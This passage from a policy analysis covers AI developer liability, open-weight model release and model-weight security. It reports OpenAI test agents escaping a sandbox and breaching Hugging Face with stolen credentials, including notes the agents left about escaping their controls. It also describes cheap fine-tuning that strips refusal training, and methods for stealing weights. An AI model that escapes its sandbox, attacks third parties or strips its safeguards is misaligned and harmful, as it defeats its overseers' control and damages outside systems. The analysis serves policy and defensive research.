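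The Act may not cover the engineer who takes the weights. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who are entitled to obtain information from a computer do not violate the Act by taking that information for an improper purpose. Prosecutors would probably charge the engineer with stealing trade secrets, as they did with the Google employee.

A developer is at much greater risk under hacking laws if its own agents break into somebody's computer.

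### The breach of Hugging Face

That happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on the models got onto the internet and attacked the platform. The Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

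The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes the fullest public accusation. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI had removed or omitted safeguards that it puts in its public models. Developers have a reason to do this, because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to, but it leaves the sandbox and the monitoring as the only protection. Bonta alleges that both failed, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

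The vulnerability partly counters EFF's claim, since standard practice cannot remove a flaw that nobody knows about. But staff can notice hundreds of agents on the internet even if they don't know which flaw the agents are exploiting. EFF's claim is therefore stronger for monitoring than for preventing every escape.

State officials reacted quickly. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records of the breach, including notes the agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). The officials thought OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data-privacy laws (Dempsey, *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*). Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California opened a formal investigation and issued its own subpoena by the end of September. Delaware has since also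 served one (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

The FTC widened the inquiry to a second developer. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. It also plans to make executives testify. The request for marketing material suggests that the agency is considering a deception claim, which would require comparing what the companies told customers with what they did. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, so this investigation is more closely tied to the administration's AI policy than an ordinary consumer case would be.

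Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first of two lawsuits over the breach on 29 September. LASST is asking a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to. A separate California law, in force since January, stops a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

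That second law does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST alleges that the company knew its agents were running without proper safeguards, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. But the court will have to decide whether the hacking law requires OpenAI to have known that the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, or only that they might escape. LASST may also have to show that it has the right to bring the claim, because the hacking law gives the right to sue to the computers' owner or lessee. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The liability clause in the proposed SAFE AI Act would make such a case much simpler.

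California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, avoids the question of who owned the computers. Bonta sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, which lets officials stop conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights. He argues that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and endangered everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

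Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the conduct he challenges. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta also seeks restitution and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each of the two OpenAI entities he names would owe $200,000, which would not deter a company of that size. If it found that a misleading statement had deceived a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, each entity would owe $2.5 billion. An order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than either sum, because it could require specific controls and a judge could punish the company for ignoring it.

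OpenAI replies that it has published technical and independent reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has found. The second point is accurate, since Uren lists similar incidents involving Google, Anthropic and Meta. Hand's tugboat case shows that common practice is a weak excuse for carelessness. But it is a fair argument for rules that cover the whole industry, because a court order would bind only OpenAI.

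Both lawsuits are at an early stage, and Hugging Face, which could most easily prove its losses, is not a plaintiff in either. California and Delaware also have influence over OpenAI that they lack over other developers, because both reviewed the company's restructuring in 2025. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says California secured a concession that OpenAI would prioritise safety. A quick settlement with OpenAI would therefore be poor evidence that states could get the same from a rival.

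Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the breach was not misuse. No third party's crime could break the chain of causation, and it is clear whose models carried out the attack. This is about as strong a case for liability as a claimant could expect, so if California loses, victims of misuse will have little reason to expect to win. A win would establish that a developer is liable for harm caused by its own tests, but it would not settle whether the developer is also liable when a customer uses its model to commit a crime or a thief uses stolen weights.

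Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 is a better test of that. The state is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, and its claims include negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). Action News Jax reports that the complaint refers to two shootings. If the case reaches a judgment, the court may have to decide whether the gunmen's crimes relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

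### Companies that cannot pay

Liability is meant to make a developer treat other people's losses as its own. The developer in the negligence example has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion in damage, an expected loss of $50 million a year. If it has the $5 billion to pay, it saves money by buying the $20 million safeguard. A firm with only $1 billion in assets can't lose more than that, whatever the court awards. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, so it saves $10 million a year by omitting the safeguard. After an attack it would go bankrupt, and the victims would recover at most a fifth of their losses. Only a firm with more than $2 billion at stake has a financial reason to buy the safeguard.

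Uncertainty about whether victims would win has a similar effect on rich companies. If victims could identify the developer and prove their case only one time in three, the developer's expected damages would fall to about $17 million, less than the cost of the safeguard. A court could make up for this by tripling the damages to $15 billion, but fewer companies could pay that much.

The largest developers could survive the $5 billion claim. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation is not cash, but its investors have far more than $5 billion to lose. The problem is more serious for smaller developers with powerful models, and for disasters such as an engineered pandemic, which could cost more than any company is worth.

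The usual proposal is to make developers carry liability insurance. Suppose the law required the $1 billion firm to buy $5 billion of cover. An insurer would have to charge at least $50 million a year for this risk without the safeguard, but could charge almost nothing if the safeguard worked. The firm would then save money by spending $20 million on the safeguard. This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place, so it would have to inspect the developer's systems. Unlike an auditor, the insurer would lose its own money if it were too lenient.

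AI developers may find it hard to get insurance against disasters. Insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been too few serious AI incidents to show whether the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% or 0.1%. One flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once, whereas a fire in one factory does not make fires elsewhere more likely. Insurers tend to respond to such risks with low limits and exclusions. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. A developer with a similar exclusion would have no cover for those attacks, which are the ones it is least able to stop.

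The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all operators pay into a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' reactors. More than 90 reactors share the cost, but there are only about five frontier developers. To cover the remaining $4.5 billion of the example loss, each developer would have to contribute $900 million, almost everything the $1 billion firm owns. Congress capped the nuclear operators' liability in return for their participation, and developers that accepted a similar scheme would probably ask for the kind of shield that Bessent opposes.

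## The case for keeping open release possible, and the evidence on its risks

Pressure from regulators, courts and insurers only helps if the developer can still control its model. The provider of a served model can close a customer's account, repair a filter or withdraw the model, but a developer that has published its weights can do none of this to the copies other people hold. The Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline within hours. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the same order would have removed the download page but not the copies people had already downloaded.

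A law can rule out open release without mentioning it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. If such a duty covered every copy of a model, no company could both publish its weights and comply. The final text of California's vetoed SB 1047 addressed this problem by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. Open developers could have met that requirement, but it would not have covered the copies a criminal is most likely to use.

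### What open models offer

Supporters of open release cite Hugging Face's response to a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its staff first tried to investigate with commercial models, but the models' safeguards stopped them from examining the attack code. They then examined it with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they ran on their own machines. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, concludes that restrictions would at best delay determined attackers and at worst leave defenders behind. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026), still uses an older closed model because newer ones increasingly refuse to process real attack material.

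Trusted access to a served model could solve the problem of refusals, but many defenders also need to keep their evidence in-house. SecureWorld notes that security teams use open models to analyse malware and respond to incidents where rules forbid sending data to an outside service. Companies have the same concern about ordinary business data. Lohn told the congressional commission on China that even major American firms use Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders need a capable open model, but weaker evidence that they need the most capable models to be open, since GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being months behind the frontier.

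On 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI announced the breach, more than 25 technology companies urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising their letter and counts 235 signatories by 2 August. Google and OpenAI joined within days although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. Many signatories sell chips or cloud computing, so they do more business when anyone can run a model. That interest doesn't explain why OpenAI signed, but signing didn't commit it to publishing anything.

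Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and hospitals build on models they could never afford to train, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It also warns that a few closed models become "single points of failure". In the Fable 5 shutdown a month earlier, for example, a hospital that relied on the model lost it overnight and waited more than two weeks to get it back. A hospital running an open model on its own servers would have been unaffected, but it would have had to do its own patching and security.

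The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve. The comparison only partly holds, because nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, as a programmer can find a flaw by reading source code. Fixes are also harder to spread. Most users of open-source software install the maintainer's fix, but a developer cannot make anyone replace a model they have already downloaded. Still, outside researchers do need weights for some work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that part of its own safety research depends on them.

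For most countries, the alternative to an open model is a foreign company's service. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects that restrictions without a supervised alternative would drive people towards unauthorised tools, smuggled chips and providers outside Western regulation. As evidence, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither case concerns model weights, but restrictions on weights would probably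 be even easier to evade, because copying a file is easier than smuggling a server.

If Congress barred American companies from publishing model weights, much of the demand for open models could move to Chinese ones, which American start-ups could still download. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, finds that Chinese open-weight models seem to have caught up with or passed their rivals in capability and adoption.

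### What a developer gives up by publishing

Publishing a model permanently ends several protections. AISI lists the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, control who has access, and withdraw the model. In their letter, the companies concede much of this and admit that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". If users discover after three months that a model can do something dangerous that its developer's tests missed, the provider of a served model can start blocking that use the same day, while the publisher of an open model can only warn people.

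Wrongly publishing a dangerous model is harder to correct than wrongly withholding a safe one. The developer cannot undo the publication, whereas it can release a withheld model later, after some months of lost benefits. Supporters of openness can reply that delay also does harm, since defenders go without the model in the meantime, but that harm stops once the developer releases it.

Refusals are one of the few safeguards that remain in a published model, and anyone who has the weights can train them away. *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (Harris, 2023) reports that soon after Meta released Llama 2 with a guide to responsible use, others published an "uncensored" version, which one of Harris's students installed on a laptop in 15 minutes. Publishing such versions has since become routine. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports thousands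 of them on Hugging Face, including hundreds based on gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025.

Licence terms are a poor substitute. A company with a legal department will usually obey a licence that bans military or criminal use, but Harris points out that armies, intelligence agencies and fraudsters have no reason to. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence expressly prohibited it.

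### Experiments on making safeguards last

Some leading open developers now barely try to make their models refuse dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. In AISI's July 2026 tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

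Undoing a model's training to refuse harmful requests costs very little. Gomes describes an experiment, published in 2024, in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than $0.20. They did this to both Llama 2, whose weights were public, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. A provider that offers fine-tuning can screen the training data, test the altered model and close the account, whereas nobody checks what a person does with weights on their own machine. Gomes therefore goes too far in inferring that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, which is fine-tuning.

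Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and teaches the model not to share it. A more promising approach is to keep the knowledge out from the start. A team that included researchers from AISI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text on subjects related to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about those subjects but did as well as the others on unrelated tests.

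The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the relevant biology for up to 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant to relearning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps. However, the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, so an attacker could recover some of the lost ability by connecting such a model to a search engine.

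It is hard to know whether this result extends to much larger models, which may be better at working out what the filter removed. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights, according to SecureWorld, roughly 400 times as many as the models in the experiment. The method also suits biology much better than hacking. Text that would help someone make a pathogen is a small part of biology, so a developer can leave it out without much loss. Finding a flaw in software takes the same knowledge whether someone wants to fix it or exploit it, so a developer that filtered out this knowledge would have a worse programming model to sell.

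In 2023, Harris proposed pausing open releases until removing a model's safety features took nearly as much effort as training a similar model from scratch. The 300 million tokens in the filtering experiment were less than a thousandth of the models' original training data. The experiment therefore shows that the safeguard survives a cheap attack, but not that it would survive one costing even 1% as much as the original training.

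Other researchers have tried to make the finished model resist tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the weights so that the attacks would fail. Their safeguards withstood many attacks, including some that ran for thousands of steps. A few months later, Qi and colleagues tested this and another defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that small changes to the attack, some as minor as a different random starting point, could defeat them. According to Gomes, AISI concluded in 2025 that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to remove existing protections. Defences often fail against attacks that their inventors did not anticipate. When that happens, a developer that serves the model itself can respond, but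 the safeguards on a published model have to withstand every attack invented later.

A developer can also assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and measure how dangerous the model would be without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. The company trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in hacking and in biology, the latter with access to a web browser. The altered copies still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss was perhaps slightly better at biology but not a substantial advance. OpenAI then released it.

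This is a better test than checking whether the published version refuses, because it measures what an attacker would have. Its main weakness is that the developer decides what to do with the result. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the model under its own framework and without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluation. The test also covers only the methods available at the time, so a model that is harmless with the tools of August 2025 may be more useful to an attacker with better tools two years later.

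### How much danger an open model adds

OpenAI compared its model with others to estimate marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little risk. Marginal risk therefore depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones.

In July, AISI tested models on 70 hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on attacks against simulated networks. On the tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than tasks and none had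 active defenders. A full attempt on a network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the closed models.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap with a different measure. Its *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on hacking in October 2026. The gap across all abilities seems shorter. Epoch AI put it at four months on average for the first part of 2026.

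These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. A likely explanation is that some developers have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to do well on them.

A six-month gap is useful only if defenders use it. If a company with early access to a closed model finds a flaw in hospital software, and hospitals take nine months to install the repair, they are still exposed for three months after the gap ends. The gap gives no protection against some attacks. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users to create working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly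 $1,000 each. The published fixes revealed where the flaws were, so the best response is to deliver fixes faster.

Criminals are already using open models, though nobody has measured how much harm this adds. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise since September. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to automated hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thought the tools gave them speed, scale and persistence but no new abilities.

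Supporters of openness can fairly say that most victims had neglected basic security, but cheaper attacks are still a marginal harm because they make more targets worth attacking. It is harder to tell how much of the rise comes from openness. Martin gives no figures for how many attackers used open models and how many used the illegal resellers in the NCSC's account, which sell access to served models. Without open models, criminals might have turned to the resellers, whose access a provider can at least try to cut off.

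Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, draws the much stronger conclusion that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He describes a young man in Addis Ababa who had little skill but used two closed models to break into at least 14 companies. Uren thinks a free model running on the man's own computer would now do as well. He is probably right about ordinary hacking, since the models already exist and nobody can take them back. But the argument does not extend to abilities that no open model has yet, and it relies on defenders being able to adapt. Companies can repair software within days, while developing and distributing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer, so there is a better case for holding back a model that could help someone make such a pathogen.

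The argument about foreign models is similarly limited, because it applies only to American models that are no stronger than the Chinese ones. American companies have lost the lead in open models to Chinese companies, as Lohn testified, so a ban on American open releases would leave the stronger Chinese models in circulation. It would hurt American developers and do little for security. But if Anthropic published the weights of its best model, no Chinese model would match it, and the gap that gives defenders time to prepare would disappear at once. The marginal risk of open release is therefore highest for the few companies at the frontier, which currently keep their best weights secret, partly for commercial reasons.

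Using marginal risk as the only test can also let large increases in risk build up through small steps. Suppose each new open model adds 10% to the expected harm from the models already available. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the expected harm is about 2.6 times its starting level. Özcan and colleagues make a related criticism of OpenAI's test, which compared gpt-oss with a baseline that changes over time.

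### Between a ban and unrestricted release

Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish small models freely but require them to show that a powerful model's risks are under control, with stricter conditions for more capable models. A capability threshold fits the danger better than a compute threshold does, but someone has to choose the level. A fixed limit, for example on how much a model with its safeguards removed can help a novice make a pathogen, prevents small increases in danger from adding up unnoticed. But once a foreign developer publishes a model above the limit, holding everyone else to it achieves little. Exempting equally capable models would then avoid pointless restrictions but let the least careful developer in the world set the standard. The exemption is still reasonable if it covers only models no more dangerous than one already in circulation.

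Developers can also release a model in stages, first as a service and later as weights. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, releasing four versions of increasing size over nine months while it watched for misuse. Offering the model as a service first lets the developer discover dangerous uses while it can still withdraw the model. This period has to be long enough for people to explore what the model can do and for defenders to act on what they learn. Moonshot served Kimi K3 for only about ten days before it published the weights. A few months would be more useful, and users would lose little because they could use the service in the meantime, although those who need to run the model on their own machines would have to wait.

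For the most powerful models, Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might give the weights only to verified users, much as some medical databases admit only approved researchers. That would help a company like Hugging Face, which needs a capable model on its own servers. But each additional copy would also have to be kept secure. If 200 organisations each had a 1% chance per year of leaking the weights, the annual chance of at least one leak would be about 87%. Meta tried such a scheme in February 2023, when it offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. Vetted downloads could work for a handful of organisations with strong security, but not for the thousands of universities and start-ups that the companies had in mind in their letter.

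Sites that host models are easier to regulate than users because there are fewer of them. A site such as Hugging Face could require publishers to supply test results, check who downloads the most capable models, and take down versions whose makers advertise that they have removed the safeguards. Harris reports that Hugging Face took down GPT-4chan, a model trained to produce hate speech, after more than 1,500 downloads. The model is still available elsewhere, so removal mainly stops casual users. It could also hinder researchers who study altered models for good reasons.

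Duties may be more effective when they apply to companies that host open models. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people who want to use it therefore need a cloud service, which can monitor queries and close accounts as the provider of a closed model can. A state or a well-funded gang could rent or buy its own hardware, but a hobbyist probably could not. But this control over hobbyists doesn't last long, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year.

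Gomes proposes building mechanisms into chips that verify what a processor is running and limit uncertified work. These could reach copies of a model that no developer or host controls, and an international body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee them. He acknowledges the problems of older hardware, verification on a very large scale, and civil liberties. Older hardware alone rules the proposal out as a near-term answer, because today's chips will keep running today's models for years and people will still be able to run small models on home computers.

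Finally, the law could hold the people who modify a model responsible for what they change. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, that is more than 3 × 10^24. SB 1047 set a similar test in 2024, but the modification also had to cost over $10 million. Both rules sensibly exempt a small business that adapts a model for its customers. But removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing power, so, as Gomes observes, the rules miss the most dangerous modifications.

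A rule about conduct would fit better than one about computing power, because it could cover anyone who publishes an altered model designed to help with serious crimes, however little computing power the alteration took. It should not cover everyone who removes a model's refusals, since the people investigating the Hugging Face breach needed a model that would not refuse. The rule would help only against people the authorities can identify and prosecute, and many altered models come from anonymous accounts.

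### How the law treats open weights

The EU AI Act favours open release for ordinary models but not for the most powerful ones. It exempts developers from some documentation duties if they release a general-purpose model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers must meet all four duties in Article 55 whether or not they publish the weights.

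The Code of Practice adapts those duties in two ways. A developer has to protect a model's weights only until it publishes them. Its safeguards must also be robust enough for the way it releases the model, and the Code gives fine-tuning as an example of an attack to consider. A developer whose case for safety depends on refusals that anyone can train away for less than a dollar would have trouble showing that an open release met this standard. In effect, it would have to show that the risk was acceptable even without the refusals, much as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. The EU has therefore come close to setting a capability threshold for open release, though the AI Office has to decide where it lies.

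Enforcement against an open model will be harder. The Commission could order a Chinese developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, and large hosting sites would probably remove it. European companies would also have a strong reason to stop using it. But copies would remain on private computers in Europe and on servers elsewhere. The Commission's powers over open-weight models are therefore most useful before publication, although the Act lets a developer publish without prior approval.

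American law leaves developers mostly free to publish model weights. The security sections of the three state laws and the July FRONTIER Act cover only weights that the developer has not released, so those duties end on publication. Developers above the laws' revenue thresholds would still have to assess and report on catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department's export regulations also generally do not cover published technology, so a licence requirement like the one on Fable 5 would have to come before the weights were released. It would probably face a free-speech challenge.

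US policymakers are more concerned about Chinese open models but have mostly avoided banning them. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have prohibited Americans from downloading models such as DeepSeek R1, on penalty of up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies, according to TechInformed. It did not become law. The proposals of late 2026 are milder. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that the government had not put the developers of Chinese open models on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, despite allegations that some had used distillation to copy American models.

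In November the Trump administration was considering whether to require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped that publicity would discourage companies from relying on Chinese technology without angering industry or Beijing. Disclosure might reduce that reliance, but it would not reduce misuse, because criminals who download Qwen would not disclose that they use it.

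## Whether model weights can be kept from a well-resourced state

Keeping a model closed limits who can use it only as long as nobody steals its weights. A careful developer can make theft hard for criminals and for a single dishonest employee, but experts disagree about whether any defence would stop an intelligence service that made stealing a particular model its priority.

### RAND's five levels

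*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale, which describes the protection needed against five grades of attacker. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimates which attackers could use each one.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What the developer adds |
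|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Standard products and good habits, such as multifactor login and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
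| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Moving from SL1 to SL2 mostly means applying familiar security practices thoroughly. At SL3 the developer has to assume the attacker is already inside, as an employee or with an employee's password. At SL4 the developer builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. At SL5 it puts security ahead of keeping the service running, so engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to repair an urgent fault.

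RAND's security levels SL4 and SL5 can involve the same state making different amounts of effort. SL4 covers operations that the attacker can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the handful that a leading state cares about most. A law that requires protection "against states" therefore has to specify which kind of operation it covers.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and offered its lists as benchmarks, not as a standard for judging compliance.

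In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the leading developers, published a draft standard for the highest security level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

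### How the measures work

A developer first has to find every copy of the weights and move them to a few monitored servers, because a thief needs only the least protected copy. It then has to reduce the number of people with access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better software makes cutting access less disruptive, because most researchers need to run or adjust the model and can do both through a program that never gives them the file.

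An engineer who wants to sell the weights may be one of the few people who still have access. Under two-person control, the developer encrypts the stored file and splits the key between two people, so neither can unlock it alone. The engineer then has to deceive or recruit a colleague. This is a strong barrier to an employee acting alone, but a weaker one to an intelligence agency that can bribe or threaten the colleague too.

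Encryption normally protects the weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. An attacker who controls the machine can copy them then. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the chip. The chip first proves, with a cryptographic signature, that it is genuine and running approved software. It then blocks the rest of the machine from its memory, decrypts the weights, does the calculation, and encrypts the results before releasing them.

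RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it the fourth most important AI security priority. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps this year: Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of the protection, and commercial designs do not cover physical attacks on the chip. An AI developer cannot close these gaps alone, since new hardware features take years to develop.

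Isolation is the most disruptive measure. In the draft standard, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is within a single building and is part of a larger network with no outside connections. Nobody may write code interactively in an enclave, and every program must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it can run there. Researchers and AI agents try out new ideas in the larger network, where the rules are looser.

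Attackers can still reach an isolated network. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that was cut off from the internet, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. AI developers must also keep importing new training data, which an attacker may have altered to plant a hidden fault in the model. The draft requires developers to screen all of this data but states that even the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

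Finally, some staff need access to the most sensitive areas. The draft sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Only people in the top tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to exclude foreign agents, and leave open whether the government would have to help.

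### How long it takes to steal a terabyte

A frontier model's weights are a very large file, which makes them harder to steal than a password or a design document. One way to exploit this is to cap how fast data can leave a building, an idea that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits to a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy it out at three transfer speeds, and the effect of compressing it first.

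| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (1 terabyte) | At 1.15 bits per weight (144 gigabytes) | At 0.1 bits per weight (12.5 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 13 seconds |
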